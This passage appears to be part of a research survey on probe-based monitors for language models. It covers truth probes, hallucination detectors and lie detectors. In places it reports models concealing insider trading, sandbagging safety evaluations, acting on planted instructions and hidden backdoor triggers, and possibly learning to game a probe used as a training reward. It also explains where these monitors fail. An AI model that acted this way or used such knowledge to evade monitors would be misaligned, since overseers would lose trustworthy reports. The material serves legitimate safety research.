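where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number in the activation has a variance of 100 and the second only 0.01, with no correlation between them, the new measure is 0.998. The second number is nearly the same for every statement, so it hardly affects the scores, and the two probes rank statements almost identically.

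Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising because the measure is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that agrees with one trained for the task will usually do well at it. The measure also requires labelled examples of the new type of statement, so operators can't use it to predict poor transfer to a type that nobody has thought of. But the result is a good reason to distrust claims that two truth directions are unrelated because they are nearly at right angles. Those claims include some of Poulis and colleagues' comparisons between prompts, although their transfer tests don't depend on the angle.

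The experiments suggest that a probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of general and specific directions, and only the general part helps on other kinds. The size of the general part depends on the layer, the prompt and whether the model has computed the answer by the token where the probe reads. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible. They cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably.

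Steering gave the opposite ranking. Ying and colleagues tested the directions in the smaller Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. Most of the specific directions increased this difference, with an average gain of 0.05, or about 5% in the odds. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that a good detector can steer poorly.

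### A scholar in the year 1500

If a model's answers don't depend much on its truth directions, its answers and its probe scores could change together without one causing the other. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When prompted to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, the models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

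Changes in what the model represents as true seem to explain little of the persona's effect on its answers. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised the acceptance rate from 5% to 65%, for example, removing the truth directions would bring it down to no lower than about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when light fine-tuning created the persona.

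Ghosh is fairly confident about the size of the effect but less confident about the mechanism. The experiments used only linear probes, so a nonlinear copy of the information may have survived the removal. Marks and Tegmark had earlier changed outputs along a truth direction. That doesn't contradict Ghosh's result, because a direction can influence an answer even if a persona changes the answer by other means.

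The more immediate problem for a monitor is that a persona shifts the probe's scores. It makes the model more likely to state a falsehood and the probe less likely to flag it. A high truth score is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true when users can assign the model a character. A monitor could run the claim through the model again without the rest of the conversation and read the probe there. The low acceptance rates without the persona suggest that this would often work, though it requires an extra pass. Editing the truth direction to correct the model's answers looks much less promising.

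*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a much weaker effect of role-play on the probe. It compared false statements that a historical figure would have endorsed with statements, also false today, that the figure would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. After fine-tuning to play such figures, Llama-3.3-70B readily asserted their beliefs, but the probe's scores for those beliefs barely rose towards those of true statements. When challenged, the model playing Darwin backed away from its claim about the aether and claimed ignorance of physics.

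The two results may be compatible, because scores can rise noticeably and still stay well below those of true statements. The studies also used different personas, methods and models, so how far scores move probably has to be measured for each model. Some kinds of training clearly affect the scores more than adopting a persona does. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material, such as risky financial advice, can make a model misbehave much more broadly. In the same study, this kind of training raised the probe's scores for false claims that excused historical atrocities, and the model often defended those claims when challenged. A monitor that uses the trained model's activations would then be least reliable on the claims that most need flagging.

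### Reading what a text states

A truth probe needs a finished statement to score. An operator may instead want to know what the model has understood from a document, to compare it with the model's answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that tries to recover this understanding from the activations as logical propositions. For example, it tries to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the model's activations on the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

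The method first uses ordinary probes to find the names and occupations, here Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. These probes don't show who does which job, so the second step uses a small set of directions in which words that belong together have similar activations. Suppose that, in two such directions, Greg is at (1, 0), Laura at (0, 1), nurse at (0.9, 0.1) and physicist at (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the corresponding coordinates and adding the results gives 0.9 for Greg and nurse but 0.2 for Greg and physicist, so the method pairs Greg with nurse. It pairs Laura with physicist because that pair scores 0.8, while Laura and nurse score 0.1.

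Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The more important test used three situations in which models give answers that don't match the text. In one, the prompt contained a planted instruction to answer wrongly. In another, the researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appeared. In the third, gender stereotypes about occupations distorted the answers. The propositions decoded by the probes were more faithful to the text than the answers were, which suggests that the models had often represented the text correctly and that the errors arose later.

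A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the model's answer contradicts the decoded propositions. This would catch a model that misreports a document, but it would miss errors in the document itself, because the propositions only record what the text states. The method also needs a separate probe for each category, such as names, countries or occupations, and someone has to choose the categories in advance, so the method suits forms and records with a fixed set of fields much better than open-ended conversation.

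## Whether a claim the model has just written is supported by fact

A truth probe scores a statement that somebody has supplied, but a model's own errors usually appear inside longer answers. An answer may include one wrong date among a dozen right ones, or credit a real scientist with a paper that doesn't exist. A hallucinated claim is a specific statement that a model presents as fact but that reliable sources don't support. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model represents the claim as false.

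Monitors can flag many unsupported claims as the model writes them, and one system then prompts the model to withdraw or correct them. The monitors seem to depend mostly on signs that the model is unsure, so they can miss errors the model makes with confidence.

### Unsure errors and confident errors

Suppose a model writes that a minor painter was born in 1871, when the right year is 1868. If the model never learned the year, its activations can't contain 1868 for a probe to compare with the answer. They may still reflect the model's lack of information, which a probe can learn to detect. But if the training text repeated the wrong year many times, the probe won't be able to distinguish 1871 from a well-known fact. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) likewise distinguishes errors caused by wrong stored knowledge, which usually show little uncertainty,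 from errors caused by missing knowledge or chance in the choice of words, which uncertainty often reveals.

The problem is easiest to see in semantic entropy, a popular detector that needs no probe. It samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split evenly between 1868 and 1871, H is 0.69. If all ten give 1871, H is 0, exactly as it would be if all ten were right.

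Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors, since an answer that begins "I'm not sure" warns the reader. They tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on quiz questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. To sort the errors, they rephrased each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions. Some errors disappeared under another phrasing, and others persisted. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", it admitted doubt instead of repeating most of the persistent errors. Only 4% of the wrong answers remained both persistent and confident throughout. The detectors missed half of those, compared with 31% of the errors on questions where the model had admitted doubt at least once.

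The detectors in these averages performed very differently. Those that read the model's internal states did best on the persistent errors, and those that relied on the wording of the answer did worst, which is encouraging for the use of probes.

A model can make a confident error even when it knows the correct answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then changed the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be accurate, and the models got 3 to 14% of these questions wrong. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to stick to the facts. Steering towards the activations of correct answers corrected 13 to 21% of such errors, compared with 5 to 7% of errors on questions that the model had never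 answered correctly.

Some of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, and general methods for reducing hallucinations worked disproportionately badly on these. A probe trained on such cases did 1 to 5% better. So the activations may contain some sign of a confident error, but a detector that relies on signs of doubt will tend to miss such errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

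Much of a model's uncertainty about facts begins with the name of the thing it is writing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that respond to whether a model can recall anything about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about each, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between, though a lucky guess could still put a name in the wrong group.

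For each feature, they read the activation at the last token of the name and computed

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it).

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 for players. If the same feature scores only 0.3 for songs, it isn't a general detector of unfamiliar names. The researchers therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*.

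These features also had strong effects in steering, unlike many features that detect a concept well. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of the 100 questions of each type. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often than usual. Adding the known-name feature to a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, made the model give him a birth date, 1 August 1994, instead of declining. The SAEs came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so later training apparently used a signal that was already there.

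The shifts were large, about twice the length of the activation. Random features added at the same strength served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The likely mechanism is that certain attention heads, which normally extract facts about a name and move them to the end of the prompt, attended less to the name when the unknown-name feature was stronger.

A name feature has a gap as a monitor, because it can mark a player's name as familiar even when the model gets his birthplace wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched for a second kind of feature at the last token before the reply. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. The best feature in Gemma 2B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, it activated on passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause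 of a fire still under investigation. The feature is a modest predictor, and because it gives one score before the answer starts, an operator can't use it to find which of sixty claims in a long answer is wrong.

### Flagging invented details as they appear

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token. They concentrate on names, dates, places, numbers and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text, so a checker can look up a date, for example, before the sentence ends.

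The training data came from over 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, court cases and famous people, each asking for as many specific details as possible. Several open models answered them. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each detail as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Unsupported and unverifiable details both counted as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail that the search didn't find was labelled a hallucination.

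A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Some of a probe's apparent mistakes will therefore be mistakes in the labels, and a probe may also have learned some of the labeller's tendencies.

The probe is linear and reads a layer close to the end of the model. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training has to deal with the fact that an incorrect phrase is mostly made of innocent tokens. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. The loss is

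L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, maxᵢ pᵢ),

where ℓ is the log loss used in logistic regression. The first sum covers tokens i, with a weight wᵢ of 10 for tokens inside a detail and 1 elsewhere. The second covers whole details s and looks only at the highest-scoring token in each. Over the course of training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe learns from every token, and later it needs only one high score in each wrong detail and none in the right ones.

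A stronger version of the probe uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the model's own layers. The adapters make the activations more useful to the probe, but they also change what the model writes. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities mostly prevented this. With the penalty, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.890 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe.

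The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own token was, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The training data contained no medical conversations from the second column's source and no mathematics problems.

| Detector | Long answers | Long medical answers | Quiz answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
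| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes have their largest lead on long answers, where next-token uncertainty is a poor guide because a sentence can continue in many ways. Short quiz answers are much easier to label, but they were a poor substitute for long answers as training data. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

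At a 10% false-positive rate, the linear probe found 65% of the hallucinated details in long answers, and the LoRA version found 72%. Hallucinated details are common, so the base-rate problem is much milder here than with harmful requests. Suppose an answer contains 65 details, of which 15 are wrong and 50 are right. The linear probe would flag about ten of the wrong details and five of the right ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. That might be accurate enough for underlining doubtful details, but checking five false flags in every answer would be tiresome for a reader.

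Token scores work poorly for deciding when a model should abstain. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B tried to answer about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues then made the model abstain whenever any token's score crossed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical.

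When a probe on one model was tested on text that another model had written, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The model reading the text hadn't invented anything, so the probe can't depend on a trace left by inventing a claim. More likely, it measures how well a claim fits what the reading model has learned. Probes on larger models did better, and text written by larger models was harder to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger model's correct claims.

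Simhi and colleagues were more cautious about sharing data between models. They looked at errors that models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. These errors barely overlapped between two models, and a probe trained on a model's own errors detected them better than one trained on generic data. Their result may differ because of the type of error involved. Most models lack knowledge of obscure facts, whereas errors on familiar facts depend on the particular model and prompt.

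Even with better labels, checking details one at a time can miss a false sentence whose details are all real, such as one that wrongly connects a real senator to a real treaty. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed for them.

### A monitor that asks for a correction

Prasad and colleagues, at Goodfire, built a monitor that gets the model to respond to each flag. They ran Gemma-3-12B-IT on Obeso and colleagues' prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted nearly five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. It couldn't settle the rest, or its two checks disagreed.

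To find the claims, a small transformer probe reads a middle layer and predicts, at each token, whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. An attention probe then reads all the tokens of a claim at two layers and estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. If this reaches 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation with a prompt that describes the answer as a student's and the claim as flagged by a grader. Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim and write a short passage that does so. In the inline version, the system inserts a retraction or correction into the answer and Gemma continues from there.

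The attention probe's AUROC was 0.94 on validation data. In use, with inline corrections, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Its task was harder there because it had to find the claims itself instead of receiving Gemini's boundaries, and it read a retrained version of Gemma instead of the original. But AUROC and recall are different measures, so the drop in performance may be smaller than it looks. The monitor raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer among roughly 50 claims that weren't wrong, a false-positive rate near 2%. If the scores of right and wrong claims followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would imply a recall of about 55% at that rate. The probe may therefore have ranked claims almost as well in use as in the test. The researchers also didn't tune the threshold for this setting.

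After retraining, and with the best of 32 attempts at each response, Gemma fixed 22% of the errors that the monitor caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. So of every 100 errors in the text, the monitor missed 44, and Gemma fixed 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

A good retraction can be simple. Gemma cited a 2018 paper on wearable electronics that doesn't exist, then wrote that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the citation needed checking. Gemma also invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, but that retraction was bad because it cast doubt on the case itself, which is a real and important US Supreme Court tax decision.

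### What makes up the 58% reduction

The study's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This figure combines three effects, which are easier to follow using the average number of errors per answer.

| Stage | Errors per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Retrained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Retrained model, with responses inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
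| After counting what the responses fixed or spoiled | 7.4 | 13 |

The ten points in the second row are errors that the retrained model no longer makes, even without a monitor. It still makes about 63 claims per answer, so it isn't simply saying less. The last row subtracts 3.1 errors that Gemma fixed or retracted and adds 0.9 correct claims that it wrongly overturned.

The largest effect is in the third row. Once the answer contains a few corrections, Gemma makes fewer errors in the text that follows. It also makes about 7% fewer claims, but the share of claims that are wrong falls from 25% to 16%, so most of the drop in errors is not due to making fewer claims.

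Over half of the total reduction in errors needs no retraining of the language model, since the original Gemma made about 31% fewer errors with the same monitor and inline responses. About 26 points of this came from fewer errors in the text after interruptions, and 5 from the responses. The original model resolved only 21% of the caught errors, so the content of its corrections can't have helped much. Interruptions may make the model more careful, and a run with interruptions at random places would show how much depends on the monitor's choice of claims. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retraining, because the original model had one attempt at each response and the retrained model had 32. With a single attempt, the retrained model's reduction is about 57%.

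A single run of ordinary fine-tuning on graded corrections and retractions gave 39%. Retraining with the probes as a reward therefore seems to have contributed to the result, though the monitor accounts for a large part of it.

The inline version has drawbacks that the 58% figure doesn't fully reflect. When the monitor wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma kept the claim 29 to 44% of the time, but the retrained model almost never did. This is probably because Gemma could earn a positive reward in training only by correcting or retracting. Users of the retrained model therefore depend on the monitor's precision alone to keep correct claims from being changed or retracted. The insertions also derailed the text in about 3% of answers. For example, when asked about a Supreme Court case on the Silverthorne Lumber Company, Gemma wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept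 discussing it and retracting what it had said.

### Probe scores against the model's own grades

Two further probes evaluate Gemma's responses, one for corrections and the other for retractions. They were trained on about 628,000 responses that Gemini had graded with web search. Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with the obvious alternative of asking Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10.

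In this test the original model wrote up to 256 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote determined whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and then either the probes or the written grades selected the best response of that kind. A single response resolved the error 17% of the time. Choosing among 256 responses by written grade raised this to 22%, and choosing by probe raised it to 34%.

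The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations rank the responses well but that Gemma can't express this ranking when asked. The probes may also have done better because they had learned Gemini's standards from hundreds of thousands of examples, while Gemma had only a prompt. In addition, grading 256 responses on a scale of ten grades produces many ties, which the probes' finer scores avoid.

Evidence from other models suggests that training data is only part of the explanation. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination. The models' judgements had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, and fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences to answer this question hardly improved it. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked if it was sure it knew a name, even for names it didn't know.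 Habits like this affect a model's written judgements, but a probe reads the activations before the habits take effect.

### Using the probes as a training reward

The same two probes supplied the reward for retraining. For each flagged claim, Gemma wrote 32 responses, and reinforcement learning made those scoring above the group's average more likely. Unreadable responses lost 0.2 points, and vague ones scored zero. A retraction could score at most 0.65 and a specific correction at most 0.95, because retracting is easier. The researchers also adjusted the reward during training, aiming for about 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

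Some pressure of this kind was necessary. After 60 steps, Gemma properly retracted half the errors the monitor caught but fixed only 3% of them. By step 360, it fixed about 17% and retracted 36% with a single attempt.

This reward is attractive because it is cheap. Over the first 300 steps, it cost about $3,800 in computing time, while the search fees alone for grading the same responses with Gemini would have been about $344,000. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written grades as the reward instead, and the model hallucinated more.

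The general objection to training against a monitor is that the model may learn to satisfy the probe without acquiring the property the probe is meant to measure. Prasad and colleagues reply that, during training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The model in training can therefore raise its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. They also use the frozen copy to check that the text is readable and specific.

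The results give this reply some support. The share of caught errors that Gemma resolved in a single attempt with no insertions rose from 17% to 52%, according to Gemini's grades. The probes also selected equally good responses whether they read the frozen copy or the retrained model. If Gemma had learned to hide its errors from the monitor, recall should have fallen. It barely changed without inline responses (62% to 61%) but fell from 62% to 56% with them. That drop could be a small sign of evasion, or the errors left in the cleaner text could have been harder to spot.

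However, using a frozen copy prevents only one way of gaming the monitor. A model can still find wording that moves the copy's activations in the right direction without being more accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might lead to this. The protection also ends when training does, because the deployed monitor reads the retrained model's own activations to avoid running two models.

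Gemini produced the labels that trained the probes and, with the same prompts and tools, graded the final results, a weakness that freezing does not address. If Gemini tends to accept confident corrections that name a plausible alternative, the probes would learn to reward such corrections, Gemma would learn to write them, and Gemini would grade the errors as fixed. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, using their own web searches, but they give no error rate. Grades from people, or from a different model with its own sources, would better show how much of the 58% is a gain in accuracy and how much is agreement with Gemini.

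## Whether the model believes what it says

When a model gives a wrong date, it may be mistaken, or it may have the right date in its activations and give a different one anyway. A monitor for unsupported claims can treat both cases alike, but checking a model's honesty requires separating them by establishing what the model believes. Probes are fairly good at detecting lies that a model has been prompted to tell, but researchers disagree about how well they detect lies learned in training. In 2026, two groups tested several of the same models and drew nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they questioned the models and scored the answers differently.

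### Lies, knowing falsehoods and deception

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. They don't require an intention to deceive, although everyday usage does. They do require the model to know, during the conversation in which it makes the statement, that the statement is false. Some earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

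Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods, a slightly different category. A response r asserts a set of statements S, and C is everything that comes before r. The response contains a knowing falsehood if, for at least one statement s in S,

Bel_M(¬s | C),

which means that the model M, in context C, believes s to be false. The statement may in fact be true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, on instructions to mislead the user, answers "Canberra". The answer is correct, but it is still a knowing falsehood.

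Deception means trying to give somebody a false belief by any means, so it overlaps with both categories without matching either.

| Case | Does the model believe the statement is false? | Knowing falsehood? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tells a user that it ran the tests, although its log shows that it didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model misremembers a date | No | No | No |
| Nine tests failed and the tenth passed, and the model reports only that "the last test passed" | No | No | Yes |
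| The model believes the capital is Sydney and answers "Canberra" to mislead | Yes | Yes | Attempted |
| A murderer in a story the model is writing claims to be innocent | Yes | No, since only the character asserts it | No |
| Fine-tuning has taught the model to answer "green" when asked the colour of the sky | Perhaps not | Unclear | Unclear |

The misleading report about the tests is a problem for any monitor that works by detecting falsehoods. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that such monitors rest on the assumption that deception and lying are the same thing. In experiments on three open models, Berger found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude such statements from what their probes are meant to detect, so a high score isn't evidence that the probes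 would catch them.

Role-play is harder to classify than the story about the murderer suggests. A prompt that tells the model to play a dishonest character may make it lie, or may make it adopt the character's false beliefs for the length of the conversation. In the second case, the model isn't lying by Cooney and colleagues' definition. Ghosh found that truth scores shifted when a model was given a persona, so this is a practical concern for anyone who builds a test from role-play prompts.

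The most troublesome example is the model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. It might still believe that the sky is blue, it might now believe that it is green, or it might have learned to link the question with the answer without representing the answer as true or false. The model answers "green" in all three cases, but there is a lie to detect only in the first.

### Deciding what a model believes

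To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know to be lies, which requires knowing what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem in *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector for AIs*. As Cooney and colleagues put it, showing that a model believes something contrary to what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that are detectable in at least some setting, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

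Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The context states it clearly. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed, the transcript is enough to establish the falsehood.
- The model states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Researchers find a prompt under which the model denies the claim, remove the pressure or incentive from that prompt, and check that the model now asserts it.
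- The model must have learned it in training, because it could not have done well on its training data otherwise.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript shows that it is false, and introspective if recognizing it requires other knowledge about the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same labelled transcript can be used to train probes for any reasonably capable model. In principle, a text classifier could catch them too. Probes are more distinctively useful for introspective falsehoods, since the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another.

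Labels that depend on removing pressure can easily be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, includes multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects. It counts a model as lying if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one, on the theory that the model is trying not to help. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check the answer key for the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers differed from the key on 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but spot checks by hand suggested that the source questions contain many errors, so some answers labelled as lies may be correct.

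Beliefs instilled by training are no easier to verify. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One team wrote that its models, trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The strongest evidence of an instilled belief came from models trained to assume that the user is male or female and to deny knowing it. But when Cooney and colleagues asked new questions that depended on the user's gender, a model trained to assume the user is a woman assumed a man 23% of the time.

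Much of this research used Llama 3.3 70B, which seems to be bad at reporting on itself. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. When a detector fails on a model like this, the detector may be bad, or the model may have no clear belief about its own behaviour.

### A probe trained on two instructions

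The most influential deception probe avoids some of these problems in training because its labels come from an instruction rather than a guess about what the model believes. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) presented simple factual statements to Llama 3.3 70B as the model's own replies, each under two prompts. One prompt began "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaced "honest" with "deceptive". They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt the model had received.

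The replies were identical in both conditions. The researchers also left out the end of each statement, so the probe read text such as "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false. The probe could therefore learn only the effect of the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets this effect as the intention to deceive, although "pretend to be deceptive" is also an instruction to play a role.

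The probe also did well in more realistic tests, including one in which a model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat. Cooney and colleagues cite the result as at least 96%. Ordinary chat scored far lower than text from the test scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggested that the probe might partly detect text related to deception, even when that text is honest, and judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

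Cooney and colleagues later found that the published code set the threshold incorrectly. It used a value that 1% of all tokens in the harmless responses exceed. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be a value that 1% of harmless responses exceed. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Since recall fell, the old threshold must have been too low. This can happen when short responses have unusually high scores. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and the other three have ten high-scoring tokens each. Only about 0.15% of all tokens have high scores, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed falls among the low scores. All three short responses exceed it, so the false-positive rate is at least 3% instead of the intended 1%.

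The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks responses, so its AUROC stays the same. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change recall.

### One probe or several

A probe trained on one general instruction may miss more specific kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this with 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompt pair, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

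The researchers then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the original honest-or-deceptive pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

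The larger gain comes partly from choosing the probe after seeing the results, because the best of 16 noisy scores will usually be higher than the typical one. To check for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so most of the ranking isn't luck. In a harder test, they generated new examples of each type and tested the probe meant for that type. The matched probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight. An operator who knows which type of deception to expect would probably gain something from a matched probe, though perhaps less than 0.108.

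The largest improvement came on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure the model to lie about something it knows. AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The original probe was worse than guessing, and reversing its scores would have given 0.626, so much of the improvement comes from correcting the sign of the scores.

In one example from MASK, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing, told it to protect the company's reputation, and had an airline executive ask whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. The researchers suggest that the original probe may have treated the truth as a breach of the model's assigned role.

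Such reversals seem to be common, and an operator can't correct them without knowing in advance where they will occur. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes tested gave significantly reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A probe trained on part of each of the ten datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations contain enough information to separate the examples within each dataset, though some of that information may be differences in style.

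In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions on arguments models had written about exam questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model may represent deception along many directions at once. That would help explain why probes that look equally accurate in training can fail on different lies.

Fine-tuned lie detectors, like probes, can transfer poorly. In a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers asked models for their beliefs, used threats or role-play to make them say something else, and fine-tuned detectors on the results. Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 when they were trained on half the types and tested on the rest.

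### Lies that come from training

Liars' Bench contained both prompted lies and lies instilled by fine-tuning, and in many of its settings the two-instruction probe had close to 50% balanced accuracy, no better than guessing. The uncertain labels made such results hard to interpret. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at AISI published a test that tried to fix the labels first. They compared four detectors:

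- the two-instruction probe
- a "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question
- a classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement and uses the probabilities of its answers
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole conversation, including the model's chain of thought, and decides whether the model lied.

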